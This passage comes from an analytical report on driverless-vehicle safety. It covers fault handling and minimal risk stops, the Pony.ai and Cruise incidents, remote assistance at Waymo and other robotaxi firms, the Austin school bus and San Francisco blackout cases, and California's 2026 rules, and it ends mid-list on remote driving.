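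The available crash statistics are too poor to settle the question. Tesla publishes crash rates per mile with and without Autopilot, but it learns of crashes mostly when an airbag or similar device fires, and then only if the car has a mobile signal and the antenna survives. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, so a rate based on such crashes will be lower than one based on all police-recorded crashes. Most other makers rely on customers to report crashes, so comparing brands is also difficult. Much of the driving done with automation is also on motorways, where all kinds of drivers crash less often per mile.

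For these reasons, NHTSA chose not to rely solely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other makers. It also examined the crashes individually, asking how long the hazard had been visible and what the driver had done about it. NHTSA found a pattern of avoidable crashes, but reviewing crashes cannot reveal how many others the system prevented.

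## How a Level 4 vehicle handles its own failures

A driverless car has nobody on board to notice a weak brake or a failed sensor, so the ADS has to detect the problem itself and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that ends a trip the car cannot finish. Whether this works depends on whether the ADS detects the problem and how much of the car still functions.

### From fault to stop

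Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors used to fund, published one of the most detailed public accounts of the sequence. The account is part of an inquiry into how one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. In outline, a failure in one of Cruise's cars led to the following steps.

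1. A self-check detects a fault. Many checks compare measurements that ought to agree, such as the speeds of the four wheels.
2. The ADS works out what the car can still do. Cruise called the result a "degraded state", a rank for the driving ability the car has left for reaching a minimal risk condition.
3. The ADS chooses a response within that ability, which may be to carry on, pull over or stop in the lane.
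4. If the car has to stop, it shifts into park and turns on its hazard lights, and the company sends staff to fetch it.

Cruise used five degraded states:

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A minor fault that creates no hazard | Works until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
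| DS3 | A fault that puts the driving or the fallback at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Switches to a secondary system and slows gradually, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| DS5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

A more badly damaged car stops in a worse place. A car in DS3 can look for a gap at the kerb, but one in DS5 stops wherever it is, with traffic coming up behind it.

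Leaving the operational design domain also requires a fallback, even though nothing has broken. The ADS has to detect a change in its surroundings, such as heavy rain, rather than a fault in the car. A 2026 Waymo recall concerns this kind of limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the risk was that a car would encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo's interim remedy, applied to all affected cars on 20 April 2026, narrowed the conditions in which the ADS may operate. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. Narrowing the domain should mean that fewer cars meet floodwater, but it doesn't help a car that is already on the road when the water rises, unless the ADS or the company notices in time.

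### Backups for the parts a fallback needs

To pull over by itself, a car needs steering, brakes, electrical power, a working computer and some view of the road. A Level 4 car with nobody in it therefore needs a backup for each. If a driver-assistance system loses its computer, the driver can still steer and brake.

Waymo's cars have redundant steering and braking, backup power and sensors with overlapping fields of view, according to *Waymo's Backup Systems*, a page for the general public from Let's Talk Self-Driving. If one sensor fails, others still cover at least part of its area. Fox News adds that separate power sources supply the critical driving systems. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses two batteries. EVMagz reports that if a battery or power converter fails, the vehicle can still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors.

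Backup computers differ in how much of the main computer's work they can do. The Let's Talk Self-Driving page describes a secondary computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. That computer only has to drive well enough to park. Waymo compares the newer design in *A look under our trunk* (2026) to two independent engines that normally share the full workload in parallel, with either able to take over if the other has a fault. Engineers call a vehicle "fail-operational" if it can keep working safely after a component fails, whereas a "fail-safe" one may shut down or restrict itself. Waymo doesn't say in the post how far a car will drive on one half of its computer.

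Driving far after one half has failed increases the chance that the other half fails before the car stops. Suppose, for illustration, that each half fails at random once in 10,000 hours. The chance that the remaining half fails during the minute it takes to pull over is about 1 in 600,000. If the car instead drives for half an hour to its depot, the chance is thirty times higher, about 1 in 20,000.

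The calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent. They may not be, since two computers that share a power supply can lose power together, and two copies of the same software will usually make the same mistake given the same data. Backup hardware therefore protects much better against parts that wear out or break than against design flaws. The descriptions above come from the companies themselves, not from independent tests.

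### When the ADS cannot perform the fallback

Fallback is a form of driving, so it needs an ADS that works at least in part. If every computer that could drive the car has failed, no system is left to find a gap in the next lane or keep the car from stopping on a level crossing.

The last resort is the vehicle's own failure mitigation strategy. For example, the brake controller might slow the car steadily once it stops receiving instructions. That is safer than letting the car roll on, but the controller can't determine whether the car is stopping in a safe place. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California's rules of April 2026 require manufacturers to explain how the ADS reaches a minimal risk condition. For a vehicle without a driver, they must also explain how the vehicle comes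 to a controlled stop when the ADS cannot reach that condition.

A bystander may not be able to tell whether a car has stopped to reach a minimal risk condition or because its ADS has stopped working. A Cruise car in DS5 stopped in its lane, much as a car with a failed ADS might, but Cruise counted this as a way of reaching a minimal risk condition, which J3016 allows.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition is too loose. He wrote the piece after Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. By then he had spent four years pressing for a "floor", a minimum that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He accepts that a system is at Level 4 if, while waiting for remote help, it either keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but it is doubtful whether a car that merely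 pauses in the road qualifies. His objection seems right, because a Level 4 system, unlike a Level 3 one, must be able to perform the fallback without a person, and that requirement means little if almost any stop counts.

### Errors that trigger no alarm

All of these responses start with a detected problem. But an ADS can mistake a cyclist for a signpost, or predict that a pedestrian will keep walking when she is about to stop. Nothing in the car has broken, so the self-checks find no fault and the car drives on without starting a fallback.

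Safety engineers distinguish functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, from "safety of the intended function", which deals with a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The California DMV requires a manufacturer to describe its evidence on both in its safety case, the structured argument that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

A person supervising a Level 2 system may catch this kind of error, but an empty car has to rely on its design. Developers can test more widely, leave larger safety margins, or add a simple check that brakes for anything solid in the car's path, even if the software hasn't recognised it.

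A human operator may have little time to correct an ADS's mistake, as a recall from August 2026 illustrates. Avride, another developer of automated driving, found that its ADS could respond to a developing traffic conflict by moving sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping a safe distance from it. Avride's cars carry an on-board operator who can take over, but the manoeuvre could come with so little warning that the operator had much less time to correct it before a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

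### Pony.ai: an ADS that switched itself off

Self-checks can also report faults that don't exist. On 28 October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai was driving in Fremont, California, while its ADS ran a routine check on the car's location. Computers store many fractions only approximately, so two calculations that should give the same answer can differ slightly. The check wrongly flagged one such rounding difference as a location mismatch and shut down the ADS. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Nobody was hurt.

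The recall report does not give the car's speed. At 30 mph, a car covers about 33 metres in 2.5 seconds. Firm braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples, would stop it in 13 metres and just under two seconds. A controlled stop might therefore have avoided the sign if something on board had started one as soon as the ADS shut down.

Switching off is a reasonable response to a fault only if somebody is ready to drive. Even the three seconds that Uber's safety driver in Tempe once needed after an alert would have been too long in Fremont. A car that cannot confirm its position can still detect the kerb and nearby vehicles. The car in Fremont would have done better to treat the mismatch as a reduced ability to drive, and to slow down and stop while it could still steer. A second computer might not have helped, because if it ran the same check on the same numbers, it would probably have shut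 down too.

Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and had updated all three affected systems by the next day. It filed the recall in March 2022, after NHTSA told the company it believed the ADS had a safety defect. The remedy removes the false alarm by changing how the check interprets rounding errors, but it does not affect what happens to a moving car when the ADS shuts down for a genuine reason.

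California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in December 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2022). By late 2022, the state had allowed the company to test again, but only with a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly.

### Cruise: a car that stopped and then moved off

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because traffic coming the other way blocked her path. Exponent's analysis for Cruise describes what followed, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

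- 2.9 seconds before, the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The ADS in the Cruise car had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it planned only for conflicts with its own path.
- 0.78 seconds before, she landed in the Cruise car's lane.
- 0.25 seconds before, the ADS began to brake and steer right. It was no longer tracking her reliably as a pedestrian, but it had detected that something occupied the space ahead.
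- At impact, the car was travelling at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel then ran over her.
- 1.78 seconds after, the car came to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds after, it set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It reached 7.7 mph.
- 5.8 seconds after, a self-check found that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other wheels. The car entered a degraded state and began to stop.
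- 8.8 seconds after, it came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise's software chose whether a car pulled over or stayed put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

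But the software classified the impact as a side collision. It had inferred the woman's position from tracking data recorded just before the impact, when most of her body was hidden from the lidar (laser) sensors and only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. After a side collision, the software was meant to stop the car in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The ADS therefore rejected a valid stopping place and drove on to find another.

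Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, but the software never identified them as part of a person. Backup sensors could not have solved this, since the camera had already captured the necessary images. A fault check eventually stopped the car because of a mismatched wheel. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which draws on the same inquiry, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet without that check.

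Exponent and Koopman differ in emphasis on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's crash. Koopman points to a passage in the same analysis suggesting that braking when she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. The margin was probably very small. She was about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, and the car was doing 18.4 mph. At 7 m/s² it needed about 4.8 metres to stop, which left roughly 0.2 seconds to react. Koopman's other criticism, that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, is easier to accept. The car sped up because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, and at a lower speed it would have had more time.

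Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary after this collision. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet that drove as far would have had between zero and six such collisions.

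### How Cruise lost its permit

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless vehicles on 24 October 2023, and the company stopped its driverless fleet two days later. Much of the DMV's complaint concerned a meeting on 3 October. The DMV accused Cruise of showing only part of the video there and leaving out the second movement, which the DMV said it had learned about from another agency.

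The investigators Cruise commissioned were milder on one point. They found that employees had played the full video, or tried to, in their meetings with officials that day, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it in several of them. In the DMV meeting, nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. The investigators found no proof of an intention to mislead and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound." They interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but no regulators, so their account of what people saw in those meetings is one-sided.

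Cruise never regained its permission to operate without a human driver. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, who resigned. The company also cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service and kept the technology for its driver-assistance system, Super Cruise.

### Staying put or pulling over

In Fremont, the car lost its ADS before it had stopped. The San Francisco car stopped, but then moved again, which was the serious mistake. Koopman argues that "minimal risk condition" is misleading here, because a stable stop reduces risk only relative to something else, and the standard does not guarantee that the remaining risk is small. He recommends that after a collision, a car should not move at all until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

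He would also have the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Koopman suspects that public criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport officials complained of driverless cars stopping in traffic for between a few minutes and several hours, often at junctions and on streets with public transport. In August, after further incidents in which Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, the company agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. Sudden stops also carry risks. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking that led to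 rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

The right default therefore depends on why the car is stopping. If a sensor fails on a busy road and the ADS can still drive, pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane. After a collision, the case for staying put is much stronger, because the impact suggests that the car's picture of its surroundings was wrong, and the car would rely on the same picture to move again. Blocking a lane for a few minutes while someone checks under the car is a minor harm compared with the injuries that moving it can cause.

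## Remote assistance: how a distant person advises a driverless car

A driverless car that is working properly can still encounter something its ADS cannot interpret, such as traffic cones that might close either of two lanes. Stopping briefly is usually safe, but it blocks the road and does not get the passenger to their destination. Robotaxi companies therefore employ people, sometimes thousands of miles away, to respond when a car sends a request for guidance.

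Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person sends to an ADS, which keeps driving. Remote driving is when that person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Tesla allows remote driving at low speed as a last resort. In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, issued a best practice that distinguishes the two. Under it, a remote assistant may make suggestions, but the ADS alone determines how to carry them out safely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, led the work on those definitions.

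### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones. The company added details in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Together, the two documents describe roughly the following exchange.

1. The ADS cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question. It may also send one when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
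2. Waymo's system matches the question with a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the ADS has detected. The agent can also rewind the pictures to see how the scene developed.
4. Meanwhile the ADS stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says it settles the vast majority of its questions before an agent has answered.
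5. The agent answers. On average, a reply arrives within seconds of the request.
6. The ADS checks the answer against what its sensors now show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
7. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. If the first car still cannot proceed, roadside staff go out to fetch it.

One of Waymo's demonstration videos shows the sixth step. An agent has suggested a route, but the ADS has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way, so the car waits. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests that it rejoin the road, and it does.

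The agent's contribution can be anything from a single word to a line drawn on a map:

- confirming a scene, for example whether a traffic light is dark or whether the last passenger has left the car;
- choosing a lane, either by marking another one as closed or by asking the ADS to use a particular lane;
- approving a plan that the ADS has worked out but will not carry out unaided;
- proposing a path for the car to consider, which Waymo keeps for the most complex cases.

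Other companies divide the work differently. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has its agents approve or suggest manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, an agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because the ADS has become better at going round them by itself. These are shares of all sessions, so they don't show whether Motional's vehicles need help more or less often than before.

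A person who draws a path for a car is doing something close to driving it, and some critics think the industry's vocabulary hides this. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever their makers call them, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. Under SAE's definitions, the assistant is not a driver, since the ADS does all the real-time steering and braking. But Koopman is right that the safety of the two should be measured together, because a bad suggestion can cause harm even if the assistant never touches a control.

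### Advising a car and supervising one

A Level 2 driver has to notice that something is wrong, whereas remote assistance relies on the ADS to detect when it can't interpret a situation reliably. If the ADS makes an error without detecting it, the car doesn't request help and no remote agent learns of the error.

Waymo's remote agents see a car only when it sends a request, and nobody at the company watches the road for it. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight throughout its journey. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but assist only when a vehicle requests help.

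This spares the agent the long, uneventful monitoring that drivers in the Volvo and Tesla trials handled so poorly. But unlike a driver who has been paying attention, an agent joins partway through, without knowing what happened in the last half-minute. The agent has a few seconds to work it out, and the rewind function helps only if they use it.

A Level 2 car may crash if its driver reacts a second late, but a Level 4 car has to stay safe even if a remote assistant never replies, by performing the fallback itself if necessary. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a specialist's failure to respond should not affect a truck's safety, and the truck would do something like pull off the freeway. Waymo's cars are also supposed to find somewhere to pull over if they lose the connection.

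A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how the car and the remote agent divide the work in an emergency. An empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl hurried out between queuing vehicles, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved only afterwards, calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb.

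### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. All the agents certified for the most complex work, such as dealing with the police or the aftermath of a collision, are in the United States.

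With 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, there are about 43 vehicles per agent. Averaged over the 168 hours in a week, the fleet drives about 24,000 miles in total each hour, or about 340 miles per agent on duty.

Those ratios show that hidden people can't be driving all the cars. Even with only half the fleet on the road, there would be more than 20 cars for each agent, too many for one person to steer or even watch at once.

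Much less can be inferred from the ratios about how often the cars need help. Suppose a request takes an agent 30 seconds. An agent who did nothing else could answer 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. An agent who was busy for a tenth of the time would answer 12, or one for every 28 miles. Waymo's staffing is consistent with either case, and it doesn't show how often the answers are wrong. Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme in 2025. According to Waymo, the audit found that its policies and practices followed the 2023 best practice, but that finding is about procedure and doesn't provide a measured error rate.

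Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending a picture to Michigan and getting an answer back would therefore take about 0.3 seconds. At the speed of the car in Santa Monica, a car would travel 2.3 metres in that time, and another 23 metres if the agent took three seconds to think. This is too slow to avoid a child in the road, and Waymo does not claim that remote assistance can do so.

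When a car is waiting at a row of cones, the extra tenth of a second needed to reach an agent in the Philippines hardly matters, because the agent takes several seconds to answer anyway. But the latency figure is a median, so half of all messages take longer, and Waymo has not published its worst case.

### Congress asks for the numbers

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, testified that the company's remote agents provide guidance and that the car is always in charge of the driving. Markey asked whether a human helps the vehicle through difficult driving situations, and Peña answered "Yes" (quoted by The Blaze). Peña confirmed that Waymo had agents both in the US and abroad but could not say how many were in each, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. Waymo later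 gave the split in its letter to Markey. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the transportation secretary to investigate the use of staff based abroad.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies 14 questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) presents his findings and the delays that some companies disclosed only in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way latency |
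|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is not important for understanding how well its automated driving system performs, because the car resolves most of them without help. It added that requests per mile had fallen substantially over time. May Mobility said that companies measure this differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Nuro's reasons included security and privacy, and Tesla cited trade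 secrets.

Waymo is right that raw counts of requests reveal little about how much its cars rely on people if the software sends a request out of caution and then resolves the situation itself. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would remove most of the ambiguity the company complains of.

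Senator Markey has the weaker argument on latency. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard identifies a dangerous delay for remote *assistance*. The companies reply that an ADS does not need a person to avoid a collision. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if its staff were looking at out-of-date images. Waymo says its two US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, while Markey's office points out that the delay to Waymo's overseas staff is two-thirds longer. Both statements are true, but neither shows that the extra 100 milliseconds makes the advice worse.

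Markey's office also argues that if the companies plan for a car to pull over when it cannot reach its assistant, the car must depend on the assistant. The car does need an assistant to finish some trips. But Level 4 requires it to be able to pull over without help, and continuing through a situation it could not interpret would be worse.

Waymo's agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, but Markey's office objects that this does not test them on American road rules. Waymo trains them on local US rules. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this training is good enough because the company publishes no record of agents' mistakes in either country.

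All seven companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. By the time his office published these assurances, federal investigators had described a case in which a Waymo car followed plainly wrong advice.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus was stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier down the middle, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

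The empty Waymo car, approaching the school bus from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB. Three cars then passed the bus in the next westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth car passed on its right. An agent replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

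Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated pictures. The NTSB had reported four weeks earlier that the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing cannot explain the mistake. The licensing objection concerns the agents in the Philippines and almost certainly does not apply. Latency is also an unlikely cause. The car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when it moved off, so pictures a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The NTSB has not yet said what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent looked at it.

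The senator's office also asked why the car followed the advice. When companies promise that an ADS will reject a dangerous suggestion, they mostly mean one involving a physical hazard, such as Motional's example of an object in the planned path. Sensors can check for an object, but they help much less when the ADS has asked about a fact it is unsure of. In Austin, the lane ahead was clear, and the only reason not to drive on was the signal from the lights and stop arms, which the agent had just told the car to disregard.

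The car had been correct to stop, and the agent's answer made its behaviour worse. A more cautious design could treat the two possible answers differently. A "Yes" would keep the car stopped, causing a short delay if the agent was wrong. After a "No", the car could stay stopped until a second agent agreed or the bus pulled in its stop arms. Waymo withdraws certification from agents who make mistakes until they have retrained, but this improves only the retrained agent and doesn't stop the car from acting on another wrong answer.

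### The recall and what followed

Waymo's problems with school buses had started earlier, and some of the incidents may not have involved a remote agent. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet drives so many miles.

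Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, and on 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. By late January the district had recorded about two dozen violations, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The violation on East Oltorf Street, where the agent gave the wrong answer, was one of the later ones. The car there did stop. A software update might make cars stop more reliably, but it would not alone have corrected the agent's mistake.

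Peña said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He noted that the district had been recording over 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, but that total covers all the drivers in the area, while Waymo's comes from a much smaller fleet. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, based on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Settling the question would require a count of the stopped buses each group encountered. Koopman also notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, so other cities may have had incidents that nobody recorded.

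Doubts about the remedy have since grown. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Citing the agency's filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. This claim needs some caution because Bot Mutiny is a small site and, by its account, the filing gives no total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed.

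The NTSB's account of the January incident is still preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. When it opened the case, it expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean finishing in early 2027. Koopman says it could take up to two years.

### A blackout and a queue

One wrong answer affects one car. A slow answer can affect hundreds, if they all have the same question.

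On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that the cars operated without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm.

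Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the count includes ordinary congestion and cars queuing behind other vehicles, so not every stop was a car stuck at a dark signal. The company also said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

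Such a queue can grow quickly. An agent who takes 30 seconds per request can handle 120 an hour. At 100 requests an hour, most cars get an answer quickly. At 150, the backlog grows by 30 every hour, so a new request waits 15 minutes after one hour and 30 minutes after two. Having 43 cars per agent works as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut can make them all need it at once.

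On the evening of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between 3 and 8 pm, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. At the substation fire that had caused the blackout, firefighters had to move another Waymo car before more engines could get in. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a separate fire. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

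Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city counted at least four incidents. City staff say they were too busy to write everything down and that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. They found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

The evening's events complicate the claim that safety does not depend on a prompt reply. A car waiting at a dark junction is less likely to hit anyone than one that proceeds without advice, so the claim may hold for the car and its passengers, but it does not hold for a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind that car. The operator of a fleet this size has to count the harm caused by its stopped cars.

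Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation largely supports him. In a statement reprinted as CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The checks had caused little trouble with a few dozen cars but had become a bottleneck with several hundred.

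Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask for help less often. Reducing requests is a better remedy than hiring enough agents for the worst day of the year, because the extra agents would have little to do on other days. But this remedy is specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a failed phone network would lead to different requests or leave the cars unable to send any. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to rehearse them with the city.

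Remote staff may also do little to help when only one car is in the way. After a shooting in Austin, a local police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it clear, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### California's rules for remote assistants

The rules California's DMV adopted in April 2026 cover remote assistants for the first time. As the California State Assembly summarises them, a remote assistant is a person outside the driver's seat who can give the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or can alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The assistant can also give the vehicle revised goals or tasks, but may not drive it. This goes a little beyond giving advice on request, since an assistant who spots a danger may prompt a stop that the ADS had not planned.

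Manufacturers must tell the DMV who their assistants are, and must train and certify them for the tasks they perform. Assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. They also need a valid driving licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts, so Waymo can keep its centres in the Philippines. California's position on foreign licences is the opposite of Markey's.

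Another requirement addresses the complaint about the hotline. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated emergency line whenever their vehicles are on public roads, and to answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not be enough. First responders beside a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through the car's own voice link.

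The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials. The Assembly's summary mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for a response to its own request for help, and no minimum number of remote assistants for a given fleet size.

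## Remote drivers and on-board monitors: when a person can still drive the car

A remote assistant can tell a driverless car which lane to use but cannot steer it. Tesla also employs remote drivers, who can steer, brake and accelerate a robotaxi from a distance. For the first seven months of its Austin service, every car with passengers also carried a safety monitor, an employee who watched the road from inside. These arrangements make it harder to decide who is driving and whether a car that needs them is at Level 4.

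### Steering through a network

Anyone driving a car works in a loop. They see where the car is, move the controls and see the result. Remote driving stretches this loop across a network:

1. A camera on the car takes a picture, often 30 times a second.
2. A computer in the car encodes the picture, compressing it so that a mobile network can carry it.
3. The network delivers the picture to the operator's station.
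4. The station decodes it and shows it on a screen.
5. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves the wheel or a pedal.
6. The network carries the command back to the car.
7. The actuators, which work the steering and brakes, carry out the command.

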